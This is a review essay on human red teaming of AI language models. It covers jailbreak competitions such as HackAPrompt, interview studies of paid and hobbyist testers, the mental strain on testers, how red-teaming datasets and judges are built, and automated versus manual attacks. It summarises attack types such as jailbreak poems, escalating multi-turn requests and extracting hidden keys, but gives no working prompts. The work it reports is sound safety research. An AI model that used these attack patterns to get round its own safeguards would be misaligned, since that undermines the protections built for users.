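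Shen and colleagues call the people behind these prompts "adversaries" and their accounts "malicious", but they didn't contact any of these people and don't know what anyone did with the output. In one large group of prompts, the writers tell the model to swear in every sentence. This shows fairly clearly what kind of text they wanted but not why, since a bored teenager, a harasser and someone testing a filter could all post the same prompt. Researchers who only read the posts also can't identify people who copied a prompt and used it privately, and those people may have had quite different reasons from the person who wrote it.

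Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) report in *PrompTrend* that psychological attacks worked better than technical ones in a newer collection from online communities, but the collection contains only 198 items.

### How the goal changes what people try

The HackAPrompt competition shows how much the target can affect people's behaviour. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023) describes a contest in which more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries wrote more than 600,000 prompts. Each of the ten challenges was based on an ordinary application, such as a translator or a story generator. Competitors had to make the model produce a specific harmless sentence or reveal a hidden key. The organisers chose these goals so that a computcould check the answers and nobody had to generate anything harmful.

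The contest recorded failures as well as successes, which few of the interviewees did. In the practice area, 7.7% of 560,161 prompts worked. Of the 41,596 prompts that competitors formally submitted, 83.2% worked. The submissions alone would make attacking these models look easy. Forum posts probably give a similar impression, since people have little reason to share the failed attempts that came before a success.

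Because the goal was fixed, competitors had no reason to look for biased advice or invented facts, or to ask for anything funny. One of the twelve strategies, asking indirect questions to expose stereotypes, would have earned them no points. They also didn't have to decide what to ask for, which participant 10 had considered much of the difficulty.

The competitors were still inventive, but they concentrated on what the contest rewarded. One technique, new to the organisers, helped to stop models from adding text after the required sentence, a problem that would hardly matter to someone who wanted a forbidden poem.

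The scoring also changed how people wrote. For each solved challenge, the organisers multiplied its difficulty, from 1 to 10, by 100,000 minus the length of the prompt in tokens, then doubled the result if the target was ChatGPT. A 500-token prompt that solved a challenge of difficulty 3 on ChatGPT would score 2 × 3 × 99,500 = 597,000 points. Cutting the prompt to 50 tokens would add only 2,700 points.

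Competitors solved nine of the ten challenges within days, and nobody ever solved the tenth. Once a team had beaten all nine on ChatGPT, it could improve its score only by writing shorter prompts. Although the reward for this was tiny, prompts got shorter near the deadline, and some competitors partly automated the trimming.

Outside the contest, by contrast, the public jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected grew longer over the year, averaging 555 tokens. Some people, including seven participants in the fake news experiment, think that extra complexity helps, but the evidence for this is weak. *Don't Listen To Me* reports a correlation of about 0.2 between a prompt's length and its success. Shen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16, but they tested too few prompts to rule out chance.

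Prizes seem to have affected the choice of target too. Competitors sent 276,506 practice prompts to ChatGPT and 227,801 to FlanT5-XXL, an open model from Google, but only 55,854 to GPT-3. The organisers had expected most people to attack GPT-3, which was the default in the practice area and had fewer defences than ChatGPT. Schulhoff and colleagues attribute the popularity of the other two models to the double score for ChatGPT and a separate $2,000 prize for attacking Flan, although some competitors also found Flan easier to fool on the early challenges.

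Feffer and colleagues examined whether the wording of the instructions can matter even without prizes, using only language models as testers. They started with five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers, including ones run by Anthropic and Meta. A model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The researchers gave all of them to the same attacking model. Another model judged the results, and 20,812 attempts were usable.

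The success rate was higher with examples in the instructions (21.7%) than without them (14.4%), but lower with a definition of the harm (15.1%) than without one (18.7%). Naming the harm more precisely lowered the success rate for physical harm and harm to autonomy, but the most precise instructions worked best for psychological harm. Feffer and colleagues estimate that changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). A red team may therefore find few problems of a certain kind partly because of what it was instructed to look for.

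The results for examples and definitions are less certain than those for the kind of harm. The researchers chose the kind of harm and the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so instructions that included examples could have worked better because of something else in them.

Language models are known to be sensitive to small changes in wording, and Feffer and colleagues admit that finding some effect was close to "a foregone conclusion". They mainly measured how often attacks succeeded. The fake news experiment raises the separate possibility that examples make people less original, since the experts in it already knew many examples and mostly reused them. Feffer and colleagues don't consider their simulations a substitute for research with human testers, which they hope their results will encourage.

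## Paid red teamers: how organisations shape the work and what it costs them

An employer can shape red teaming more than a competition's scoring rules do, because it also decides who hears about a weakness and whether anyone fixes it. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China about this kind of work. Some tested their own company's products, and others worked for outsourcing firms. The interviewees also included engineers who red teamed alongside their main job, university researchers, a product manager and a crisis management specialist.

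### Seventeen participants, or fifteen

All the participants had dealt with harmful AI-generated content. Ren and colleagues excluded two people who tested AI systems in textile factories, because those two looked for defective cloth rather than harm to users. The participants were 20 to 35 years old, with an average age of 26, and only two were women. More than half had red teamed for less than a year, and the most experienced had done it for about four years.

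The paper's breakdown by employer covers 15 of the people interviewed and leaves out two. Six worked at tech companies, five at universities, two at outsourcing firms and two on government projects. The missing two are almost certainly the first people interviewed, whom the researchers used to improve their questions. One of them was 19, which is below the stated age range, and the stated average age of 26 is correct only if both are excluded.

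Most of the findings describe 15 people, five of whom are academics. The other ten are the main source for what happens inside companies and government projects.

### A working day

Some company testers also do part of the blue team's defensive work. One starts his day by reading about new AI tools and threats, then meets colleagues to plan tests, sets up a test environment and runs simulated attacks. Afterwards he sends the relevant departments a report with suggested fixes. At a company with a virtual try-on app for clothes and makeup, the team divides up the day's targets and also works out how to repair what breaks.

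Some of the work is much more routine. A tester at a social media company checks whether a bot that comments on people's posts uses banned words. He and three colleagues each take part of a keyword list, and their discussions don't go beyond it. A government project invited the crisis specialist to test its chatbot, and he received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms that government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion had compiled. His job was to write prompts to see whether the model repeated any of them.

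Other testers agreed on their targets with clients or picked up hints from developers. One outsourcing firm recruited particularly aggressive users for the red team. The university researchers had more freedom and relied on their own expertise or earlier research. Few participants used research on the people who would use the product. When asked whom they were trying to protect, participants gave vague answers, such as teenagers or people who easily believe what they read.

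Testers had more say over their methods. One outsourced tester needed a lot of convincing misinformation and couldn't find enough online, so he had ChatGPT rewrite each item in many ways. His whole team adopted the idea. But 11 of the 15 testers didn't rely on the automated red teaming tools available to them. They had high hopes for such tools but complained that the existing ones were inaccurate or didn't suit their needs.

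A tester can usually recommend a fix but can't insist on it. Developers have to make the change, and managers or clients decide whether it is worth the delay. Testing late makes it harder to get problems fixed. Eleven participants described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release.

### Resistance, inertia and "mediocracy"

Ren and colleagues use "organisational resistance" for cases in which a red team finds a serious weakness and the organisation refuses to make the necessary change. Their best example comes from an outsourced tester who worked on weather prediction software. His team got it to produce fake disaster warnings and made them entertaining, and the leaders thought they might help with promotion on social media. Then the team got into the system through a back door and paused the sensors that fed it. The defenders,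 known as the blue team, could not fix this because the flaw was in the system's basic design. The leaders, who the tester said "want the blue team to win", were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

Stopping the attack may have been sensible if the sensors were in live use. But another outsourced tester described similar pressure. On the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the blue team should win because that would save a lot of trouble later.

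"Organisational inertia" means that a red team finds few or no risks because its surroundings discourage a thorough search, rather than because the system is safe. One participant said that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults in the same places as the developers. He works at a university, so he may have been describing other people's teams. The crisis specialist's manager told the red team to use its imagination, reasoning that engineers would already have blocked any strategy documented online. That assumption is risky because strategies tend to keep working for longer than individual prompts.

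Interviews are better at identifying organisational resistance than inertia. Testers can report being told to stop, but when they find nothing, they can't easily tell whether the system is safe or the test was poor.

A company shows "organisational mediocracy" when it accepts that it has a problem but fixes only the worst of it, usually to satisfy a regulator. "Mediocracy" normally means rule by mediocre people, and the researchers sometimes write "mediocrity" instead, which fits better. A woman who worked for an e-commerce company said that it wouldn't be the least compliant in AI safety, but would "aim to be the second least". She reasoned that violations are common, that regulators would probably not single the company out, and that the safest company gives its customers a worse experience. Keyword lists encourage the same attitude, because a team can finish the list without looking for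 any other harm.

The lists of sensitive terms partly reflect China's controls on political content, so testers in other countries may have different lists. The lack of support is more general. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews research on people who try to make companies' AI systems safe and fair. Nearly all the papers it covers mention that companies support this work less than building and releasing products. Startups tend to give it less support than large companies do, although recent papers report some improvement as more firms create dedicated jobs. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) also describes red teaming in industry as competing for time within product release cycles.

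### Who gets the unpleasant work

The red teams described in the interviews were often small and junior. On one government project, six junior testers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. It is hard for interns and other junior testers to tell senior engineers that their design is unsafe, especially when the engineers outnumber them.

The e-commerce tester described how women at her company came to do all the testing for AI-generated pornography. Most of the testers were men when she joined. Men who were uncomfortable with the material, including one who told her it had affected his sex life, moved to other work or left. Managers thought women were less likely to quit and gradually gave them the job.

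This is a serious finding about one company. Ren and colleagues go further and say that red teaming often falls to women, which their interviews hardly support, since 15 of the 17 participants were men. They have better evidence that it falls to young people with little experience, although red teaming generative AI is a new job, and young testers probably recommended other young testers to the researchers.

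### Risks that testing before release can miss

Ren and colleagues argue that subtle risks to vulnerable users can stay hidden until after release. One participant's team was building a therapy chatbot with advice from psychologists. The psychologists' questionnaires were fine in themselves, but people were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them and had little patience with long ones, so the team had to shorten them. An outsourced tester said his team's survey suggested that an older person who gets false information from an AI weather or disaster alert is unlikely to trust the technology again.

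Both examples show that experts can misjudge how people will react, but neither is clearly a harm that testers missed and the public then discovered. Users were helping to test the therapy chatbot, and the team had arranged for a human counsellor to step in if someone seemed distressed. The argument is plausible, since most of the testing took place before release and involved few users, but confirming it would require a study that follows products after release.

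Ren and colleagues mainly propose red teaming throughout development instead of at the end. This should reduce resistance, because a design is easy to change while it is still a plan. It could also increase inertia, if testers spend months alongside developers and learn to think like them. Bringing in outsiders, which the researchers also recommend, would help counter this.

They also suggest using lists of known risks to find blind spots. But they report that blue teams who see such a list in advance strengthen the system against those particular attacks, so the list may work best if the red team keeps it to itself. Their other main proposal is research with both vulnerable users and those who might misuse the product. They admit that this would add work for people already under strain.

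These remedies help least with mediocracy. A company that is happy to be second worst has little reason to start testing earlier, and it lacks the leadership support and clear principles that the researchers recommend. The proposals also wouldn't give testers the power to delay a release. They are reasonable, but the interviews can't show whether they work.

### Playing the villain

Most of the companies covered in these interviews offered no formal psychological support. One outsourced tester said people had to look after their own mental health, and another participant said long sessions of labelling harmful content were mentally exhausting. Ren and colleagues conclude that red teaming generative AI is psychologically riskier than red teaming ordinary software, but they had no comparison group of conventional testers.

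In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) explain that red teaming might be harmful in a particular way because testers help to make the unpleasant material they see. To check whether a model will write racist propaganda, a tester may have to learn how racists talk and then write as one of them. She judges the output, records how she got it and starts again. The researchers call this "interactional labour". They compare it with the work of social media content moderators, who may see equally unpleasant material but review what others have posted and remove what breaks the rules.

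The argument relies on research suggesting that taking part in something distressing can do more damage than seeing it. US veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for their exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers have higher rates of depression and anxiety.

A red teamer doesn't hurt anyone by typing to a chatbot, but Pendse and colleagues cite evidence that simulating harm can still be stressful. In a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she answered a question wrongly. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress, though these were weaker when she communicated only by text.

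That last detail weakens the comparison, since many red teamers work with text. The experiment also measured stress at the time, not distress that lasts for weeks. And red teaming differs less from content moderation than it first seems, because moderators can suffer moral injury too. Pendse and colleagues rely on this idea, which means lasting guilt or shame after an act that violates your deepest moral beliefs. By the definition they quote, people can suffer it from witnessing such an act as well as from committing one.

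Both jobs involve repeated exposure to disturbing material, and many people in both work on contracts without health benefits. Confidentiality agreements can stop them from talking about their work. These similarities are a good reason to investigate red teamers' mental health, but they don't show how many red teamers are distressed, and Pendse and colleagues did no interviews of their own.

### What content workers reported

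Gillespie and colleagues also compare red teamers with moderators, and acknowledge that little empirical research exists on how red teaming affects people psychologically. As an example, they cite a study of "responsible AI content workers", people who moderate, label or red team harmful material. The study is almost certainly *AURA*, by Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 67 such workers and interviewed 22 between June and August 2023, and later held workshops with 14.

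Nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did some red teaming, mostly alongside labelling or moderation. One of the seven, who had to create as well as review sexual, violent and racist material, described reading white supremacist blogs to learn the language and bring it back to the team. Zhang and colleagues report that the better people were at red teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves for making it produce harmful output.

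Another tester worked from a ready-made list of prompts and found it reassuring to think, "okay, I didn't come up with this". Although this is only one person's experience, it supports the distinction between writing harmful material and viewing it better than any of the analogies do, because the tester was red teaming and still had to read the output.

Other results were less alarming. On average, respondents rated their sleep between "fair" and "good", and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point frequency scale. However, the 67 respondents were mostly moderators and labellers. Workshop participants voted on whether the researchers had identified the right problems. They strongly agreed that working with harmful content causes psychological and physical symptoms, but moral injury was among the three problems they agreed with least. Only one workshop participant,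 a volunteer, was an AI tester, so the votes are weak evidence about red teamers.

Pendse and colleagues make the evidence sound stronger than it is. They cite *AURA*, along with press coverage, for the claim that red teamers report nightmares and symptoms of PTSD. They also say that better red teamers felt worse about themselves, but Zhang and colleagues wrote only that they "could". The press coverage includes a newspaper essay by two former red teamers who found the work deeply distressing. The essay and the interviews show that red teaming can be distressing, but not how often it is.

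*AURA*, *When Testing AI Tests Us* and the essay by Gillespie and colleagues are not independent sources. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote all three, and both the essay and *When Testing AI Tests Us* cite *AURA* for much of what they say about red teamers.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They asked 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, which many Koreans look down on, to get language models to express prejudice against people like them. Each person was paid $38 for one session of two to two and a half hours, and filled in questionnaires about mood and self-esteem before and after. Participants experienced stress and thought more negatively about their group, but they also felt a stronger sense of agency because they saw themselves as protecting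 others from biased AI.

### Safeguards borrowed from other jobs

Pendse and colleagues divide red teaming into four tasks and look for a profession that has learned to cope with each.

| Task | Profession | Suggested safeguards for red teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a malicious person | Actors | Imagine the character as somebody else; discuss the role with colleagues afterwards; keep a separate username or chat app for red teaming |
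| Thinking about endless possible harms | Therapists | Vary the assignments; see the work as part of a shared effort to protect people |
| Recording disturbing output | Conflict photographers | Set personal limits; have a routine before and after each session; employ staff who know the job and can spot distress |
| Reviewing harmful material repeatedly | Content moderators | Make the material less vivid; pay former testers or moderators to support colleagues; keep counselling separate from the employer; tell testers what their work has fixed |

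They also suggest that a professional association, like the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, could negotiate time for debriefing and help contractors get health insurance. Confidentiality agreements usually cover the weaknesses that testers find but may not cover how testers felt, so testers from different companies might be able to support one another.

Most of these safeguards are cheap and seem unlikely to do harm, but the evidence for them comes from other jobs and is mixed. In a study of content moderators that Pendse and colleagues cite, moderators were less distressed if they talked to colleagues or if their employers made mental health services available. Using the services made no significant difference. This doesn't show that counselling fails, because people probably seek help when they are already distressed.

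Offering support isn't enough if people can't or don't use it. All respondents to the *AURA* survey had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red teamers had used it. One red teamer in the interviews didn't feel affected enough to go. Another said the wellbeing sessions weren't open to vendors, the outside companies that supply contract workers. Gillespie and colleagues criticise the organisers of public red teaming events for assuming that an event was safe because nobody visited the on-call therapists. They are right that people may avoid therapists because of stigma or fear of their employer, but low use doesn't prove hidden distress either.

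Organisers can also act before the work begins. Kim and colleagues warned applicants about offensive content and screened them for symptoms of trauma. They turned away seven people and gave them information about counselling. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the results don't show how the session would have affected people at higher risk. Zhang and colleagues recommend that job adverts describe the material honestly, and that employers offer regular training and a career path. They discussed these recommendations with workers but didn't test them in an organisation.

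Automation could reduce people's exposure to disturbing material. But Pendse and colleagues worry that it would leave humans with the strangest and most disturbing cases, and Gillespie and colleagues worry that companies would spend less on looking after the testers who remain. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (2026) describes a workshop that Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues organised on how to expand red teaming while protecting the people who do it.

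### Why hobbyists have fun and paid testers report strain

Most of the 28 people in Inie and colleagues' study attacked models for fun, while other testers report strain. Being paid can't fully explain this strain, because the paid crowdworkers who red teamed for Anthropic in an early study felt positive about the task, according to Pendse and colleagues.

Hobbyists choose their targets, which may be part of the explanation. Someone who asks a chatbot how to raise the dead can switch topics when they tire of it. At the e-commerce company, managers assigned the pornography to the women. One red teamer in the *AURA* interviews recommended asking new workers what they were comfortable with and offering them alternatives.

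The material was also often worse in paid work. Ren and colleagues found the strain greatest among people who worked with images and video, and some of the content workers in *AURA* had to deal with child sexual abuse material. Inie and colleagues' interviewees mostly worked with text and often had silly targets, but they sometimes got disturbing output too, as participant 4 did from the counselling model.

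Long hours may matter less than you'd expect. In the *AURA* survey, people who spent more time with harmful content tended to sleep worse, but weekly exposure (correlation 0.36) and hours at a stretch (0.43) each account for less than a fifth of the variation in sleep quality. Most respondents handled such content for 30 to 40 hours a week. The median for red teamers was only 15 hours a week, and an hour and a half at a stretch, which an unpaid hobbyist could match.

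Hobbyists also have more control over what happens to a result. They can post it, enjoy the replies and stop for the night, while a paid tester may have to keep it confidential and then watch the company ignore it. One red teamer in *AURA* said people only notice the work when something goes wrong.

None of the studies can separate these explanations, because people who choose the task usually also choose their hours and material. The samples also differ because hobbyists who find jailbreaking upsetting can quit, and researchers looking for active jailbreakers will then miss them, while employees who find it upsetting may stay because they need the salary.

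The contrast could also come partly from the questions researchers asked. Inie and colleagues asked people why they attacked models. Ren and colleagues asked how employers protected their mental health "when exposed to harmful content", and Zhang and colleagues asked how they coped. People who are asked how they cope will probably describe something difficult. A fairer comparison would put the same questions to both groups. To test whether choice matters, researchers could let half of a group of testers pick their topics, assign the same topics to the rest, and measure everyone's mood before and after.

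## Researchers who turn red teaming into datasets

Some red teamers publish their prompts for others to use. A red teaming dataset is a collection of prompts or conversations meant to make a model produce harmful output. To measure the attack success rate, a researcher sends each prompt to a model, and a person or a program judges the answers. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues asked 22 people who create or reuse these datasets how they decide what to include and what counts as harm.

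### Mostly PhD students

The researchers found their participants through public datasets on sites such as Hugging Face, where people share models and data. They looked only for work on language and left out images, mathematics, code generation and security exploits. All 22 participants had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. The others included a postdoc, an entrepreneur, an undergraduate and a high school student.

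Only three of the 16 people the researchers invited from industry took part, compared with 19 of the 60 others. The researchers don't say why, though confidentiality may be part of the reason. If people from industry had accepted as often as the others, about five would have taken part, so the study lost only about two participants to the lower acceptance rate.

A bigger reason for the small number is probably that the researchers started from public datasets. Companies have little reason to publish prompts that break their own products, and the search would have missed anyone who tests products but releases nothing. The interviews are therefore a good source on academic research but not on what happens inside the companies that build the models.

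### Searching or classifying

Twenty participants saw red teaming as a search through every combination of words someone could type, to find the ones that make a model fail. One PhD student called this "a very hard exploration problem", because nobody could try them all. People with this view care about how often attacks succeed, how much of the search space they cover, and how much the prompts differ from one another. Suppose 60 out of 100 prompts work, but 55 of those are rewordings of the same request. The attack success rate is 60%, but the researcher has found at most six different weaknesses.

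The other two participants saw red teaming as classification, or deciding whether a text belongs in a category such as hate speech. One was a research engineer in South Korea whose team had collected forum posts about how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot. The other looked for answers in which a model contradicted itself. Researchers with this view start from examples already labelled harmful or harmless and measure how well a system reproduces the labels.

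Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to people's training. They associate the search view with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying things and getting rewards, and the classification view with natural language processing. Their figures don't fit this explanation well. Of the 14 participants who described themselves as experts in language models or language processing, at least 12 took the search view. The search view seems to have been the normal one in the field, whatever people had studied.

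Participants started for different reasons. The entrepreneur had seen Reddit users post conversations in which ChatGPT gave detailed answers about robbery. A PhD student in Spain wanted to check whether models complied with the European Union's AI Act. The postdoc had entered a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and developed his entry into bigger projects. Others wanted to improve technical methods they already knew, or to fix weaknesses they had found.

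The researchers don't report fun as a motive, although most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed mentioned it. Some of the researchers may have enjoyed the work without saying so, because the interviewers asked about published research, and people discussing a paper tend to give the reasons they would put in it. But the postdoc clearly had different tastes from the hobbyists. Most of what they did was rewrite prompts, which he didn't much like because he felt it "does not contribute much in terms of technology".

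### Three ways to build a dataset

| Approach | Example from the interviews | Source of the definition of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse an existing dataset | Taking harmful instructions from AdvBench, a set of 500 prompts from 2023 | The earlier dataset's categories |
| Create a new one | Asking people about social stigmas, reading papers, then choosing which stigmas to cover | Published lists of risks and the creators' own choices |
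| Collect conversations between people and models | Running a jailbreaking competition or gathering forum posts | Categories chosen beforehand, or groups that researchers find in the conversations |

The researchers count 12 participants as creators and 10 as reusers, but these figures are rough. They list the undergraduate as a creator although he reused instructions from AdvBench, and the South Korean engineer as a reuser although that team's data came from forum posts.

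Some participants reused a dataset because they had few others to choose from when they started. One picked a dataset that earlier papers had used, to allow a fair comparison with their results. But people who reuse a dataset usually adopt its definition of harm too, and participants rarely questioned that definition.

Software can pass on definitions in the same way. One PhD student ran existing prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, then kept only those whose answers were rated harmful by Llama Guard, a safety classifier. Any kind of harm that either tool missed was left out of the dataset.

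These gaps can spread from one dataset to another. Suppose a dataset contains nothing about dieting advice for teenagers, and five later datasets take their prompts from it. A model that does well on all five seems to have passed five separate tests, but none of them covered dieting advice for teenagers.

Participants did notice other faults in the datasets they reused. One found that BeaverTails, a set of about 30,000 questions and answers, listed more than 100 harmful actions, many of them the same action in different words. A PhD student in Germany removed 100 copyright prompts from the HarmBench dataset because he disagreed with how its creators had labelled them. Participants also chose which prompts to use from a dataset. One mostly picked prompts about illegal acts, which he considered more serious than fake news about celebrities.

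Creating a dataset from scratch requires similar choices. A research scientist in Israel wanted to test models for prejudice against stigmatised groups. His team kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the US, so the dataset could easily miss a stigma that exists only in, say, Japan.

Two participants who collected conversations categorized harm at different stages. The PhD student in Spain set 22 categories before testing began, while the South Korean engineer's team read what people had written and then sorted it into six types of risk. A fixed list makes testing more systematic but can omit harms nobody thought of. Sorting afterwards can reveal those harms, although other researchers might group the same conversations differently.

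### One message at a time

Nineteen of the 22 participants studied single-turn attempts, in which the tester sends one message and judges the answer. The researchers count three who worked on multi-turn attempts, which take place over a conversation. The real number may be four, since the research scientist in Israel mentioned his paper on "conversational red teaming".

A single-turn dataset misses any attack that depends on earlier messages, such as the escalating requests that some hobbyists used. A model might refuse the last request if it were sent alone but answer it at the end of such a conversation. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment by Singhania and colleagues in which some models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English. They also cite a study in which five out of six models answered a harmful question in "fewer than two conversation turns", but that result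 does little to support testing longer conversations.

Single-turn testing is probably common because it is convenient. Each prompt gets one answer and one verdict, and anyone can repeat the test on another model. In a conversation, the tester's next message depends on the model's last reply, so a fixed script may stop making sense halfway through. Researchers also reinforce the habit when they reuse older datasets that contain only single prompts.

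Multi-turn testing may be more common now. The postdoc said the field was about a year and a half old, counting from ChatGPT's launch, so he was probably speaking in 2024.

### Song lyrics and cannabis

Two participants weren't sure whether to mark an answer as harmful or harmless when a model gave a user the lyrics to an Ed Sheeran song. The answer might infringe copyright, but they weren't lawyers and still had to choose a label. Such decisions can change a result considerably. Suppose 50 of the 200 prompts in a dataset ask for lyrics, and a model answers all of those and 10 of the other 150. The attack success rate is 30% if lyrics count as harmful, but about 7% if the researcher removes the lyrics prompts.

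A foreign PhD student working in South Korea had trouble with prompts about smoking cannabis because the law there differed from the law in his home country. The same advice could be legal in one country and help someone commit a crime in another, so a "harmful" label would need to include the country where it applies.

A model's answers can also differ between languages. A PhD student in China described asking a model whether using a phone for a long time would affect his eyesight. In English, it said that he would ruin his vision and sarcastically suggested getting it over with. In Chinese, it told him not to worry and to keep using the phone. Both answers are bad, but only the English one would probably trigger an offensive-language filter.

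Even an answer about bombs may be hard to judge. The undergraduate pointed out that a model might give fictional instructions that wouldn't work. Some researchers would count this as a successful attack because the model didn't refuse, while others would count only accurate, usable instructions. Telling fictional instructions from usable ones takes someone who knows the subject, and the postdoc said that judging instructions for making poison gas required professionals.

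None of the 22 participants had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. A lack of contacts doesn't always explain this, since one participant had worked with biologists on drug discovery. Ren and colleagues, however, describe red teaming projects to which a crisis specialist and psychologists contributed.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend building tests around particular groups of users, defining harm with the help of experts, and judging whole conversations. This would make the cannabis problem easier to handle, because people designing a test for users in one country only have to consider that country's laws. It would also be slower, and the results would be harder to compare with earlier work.

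The researchers criticise participants for rarely asking who might be harmed, and mention teenagers and older people as examples. The criticism is reasonable, but it partly reflects the researchers' own interests, since two of the four specialise in online safety, particularly for young people. Many of the participants were trying to invent better attacks, and a standard list of harms is quite useful for that.

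### People or programs as judges

Most participants trusted human judgement more than automated judgement, but only eight used people to check any of their results. The main obstacle was scale. One participant had helped run a competition with more than 2 million interactions. At a minute each, one person working full time would need about 18 years to read them.

The undergraduate used three automated judges, hoping that each would make up for the others' mistakes. One looked for harmful words, which takes little computing but can count a refusal that repeats the word "bomb" as a successful attack. Another, StrongREJECT, uses a language model to read and score the text. He thought it rarely made mistakes, but found that it could give the same prompt different scores on different occasions. That makes it hard for a developer to set a threshold above which a model fails the test.

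Other participants had practical problems with using language models as judges. One said good ones were expensive and that researchers should test a judge before relying on it. Another participant's lab lost access to OpenAI's models because its red teaming broke the company's terms of use. The lab couldn't have done the study without breaking them, since it had to generate harmful text to evaluate it.

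Human judges have weaknesses too. Many were students or colleagues of the researchers. One participant described his judges as well educated, with good English, but that wouldn't qualify them to assess a recipe for poison gas. Another hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and worried that some would rush to earn more. The postdoc used a program first, then a set of rules, and finally "human eyes".

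Someone has to define harm before people or programs can settle whether lyrics or cannabis advice should count as harmful. Disagreement between two people shows that the definition is unsettled. A program applies its developers' definition, so its results can look objective even when people would disagree about them.

### Is "manual" part of the definition?

Inie and colleagues include "manual" among the five characteristics of red teaming, but one of the dataset researchers defined it as "using one language model to attack another model". The South Korean engineer was unsure whether the forum users' handwritten jailbreaks counted, because the work didn't involve the "technological" kind of red teaming, and then decided that manual jailbreaking could count too.

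Unlike the hobbyists, the dataset researchers were publishing papers, often about new methods of attack, and needed results from large numbers of prompts. It seems better to treat manual work as one way of red teaming than as part of the definition, because a definition that required it would exclude someone once she used a program to vary a prompt she had written by hand.

### What automation adds and what it loses

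Automation is attractive mainly because human work is slow and expensive. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) notes that the cost of this work limits the number and variety of test cases. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) adds that automated testing can run continuously, which is useful when developers keep changing a model. The interviews give some evidence that automation improves coverage. The research scientist in Israel had a language model write prompts for each risk category, and covered more topics this way than he could with human-written prompts alone.

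*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) makes the largest comparison, analysing 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to solve 30 challenges on a platform called Crucible. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. But on some challenges that called for creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were often about five times faster.

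This doesn't show that automation caused the whole difference. Only 5.2% of users, about 87 people, automated anything, and they chose to. They may have been better at attacking models to begin with, or may have automated the challenges that suited automation. Mulla and colleagues work for Dreadnode, a security company, so they may have a commercial interest in the result.

This finding and that of *The Attacker Moves Second*, which reported that skilled people still beat automated attacks, can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Someone on Crucible who writes a program to try hundreds of variations still chooses the approach and can notice when it is wrong, which nobody does in a fully automated attack.

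The main argument against automation is that skilled testers know things they can't easily write down. Participant 14 in the hobbyist study said he had "a fair amount of intuition of what it can and can't do". He presumably got it from trying things and watching them fail, and new testers will have fewer chances to learn this way if programs do all the testing. Inie and colleagues write that reducing red teaming to an automated process would lose parts of the craft. This is plausible, but they interviewed people about manual red teaming and didn't compare it with automated testing.

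Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, also worry about losing context. They point to social media companies, whose automated moderation removed pictures of women breastfeeding and failed to detect hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar. Moderators had to work faster without more support. Zhang and colleagues would prefer tools that help testers, for example by producing variations of a prompt that an expert has written, or by making a distressing photograph look more like a drawing. They base their argument on the comparison with moderation and on their earlier interviews with content workers, and didn't test any red teaming tools.

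The testers in China who avoided automated tools might use them if they were better, so their reluctance is weak evidence that red teaming needs human intuition. One university researcher whom Ren and colleagues interviewed already used algorithms to generate his prompts.

The dataset interviews provide better evidence that people add something. The research scientist in Israel combined model-written prompts with human-written ones because he found the human ones more nuanced and they included rare cases. Participants who collected real conversations also said that people's creativity made their data varied. These are the researchers' impressions of their own datasets, but the researchers had good reason to automate as much as they could.

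Writers on both sides recommend combining people and programs, but the result depends on what the people do. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* describes AART, a system in which a program generates attacks and people help select the relevant ones or remove those unlikely to work. People who only check a program's output can throw out a bad prompt, but they may not notice that a whole kind of harm is missing. They are more likely to add it if they help decide what to test before the program starts.

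## How the work differs from conventional security testing

Participant 23 told Inie and colleagues that red teaming a model by hand is "different in spirit from cybersecurity red teaming". Two examples may explain much of what he meant.

The first example is a software flaw from *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, in which Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe their work on Microsoft's AI Red Team. They tested a generative AI application for processing videos that relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a video-handling program. An attacker could upload a specially made file to make the server send requests inside its own network, and so perhaps reach private resources. Security testers call this server-side request forgery. The second example is participant 13's poem, in which a chatbot gave him instructions for raising the dead.

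| | The video flaw | The poem |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and target | A company product, tested by the company's own red team | A chatbot and a topic that the tester chose himself |
| What makes it a flaw | Outsiders might reach private resources | The model answered a request it was apparently meant to refuse |
| Skill needed | Spotting old software and building a malicious file | Thinking of a poem |
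| Repeatability | The same file should work every time on that version | The same request may get a refusal next time |
| When to stop | When the server reveals internal details | When the tester is satisfied |
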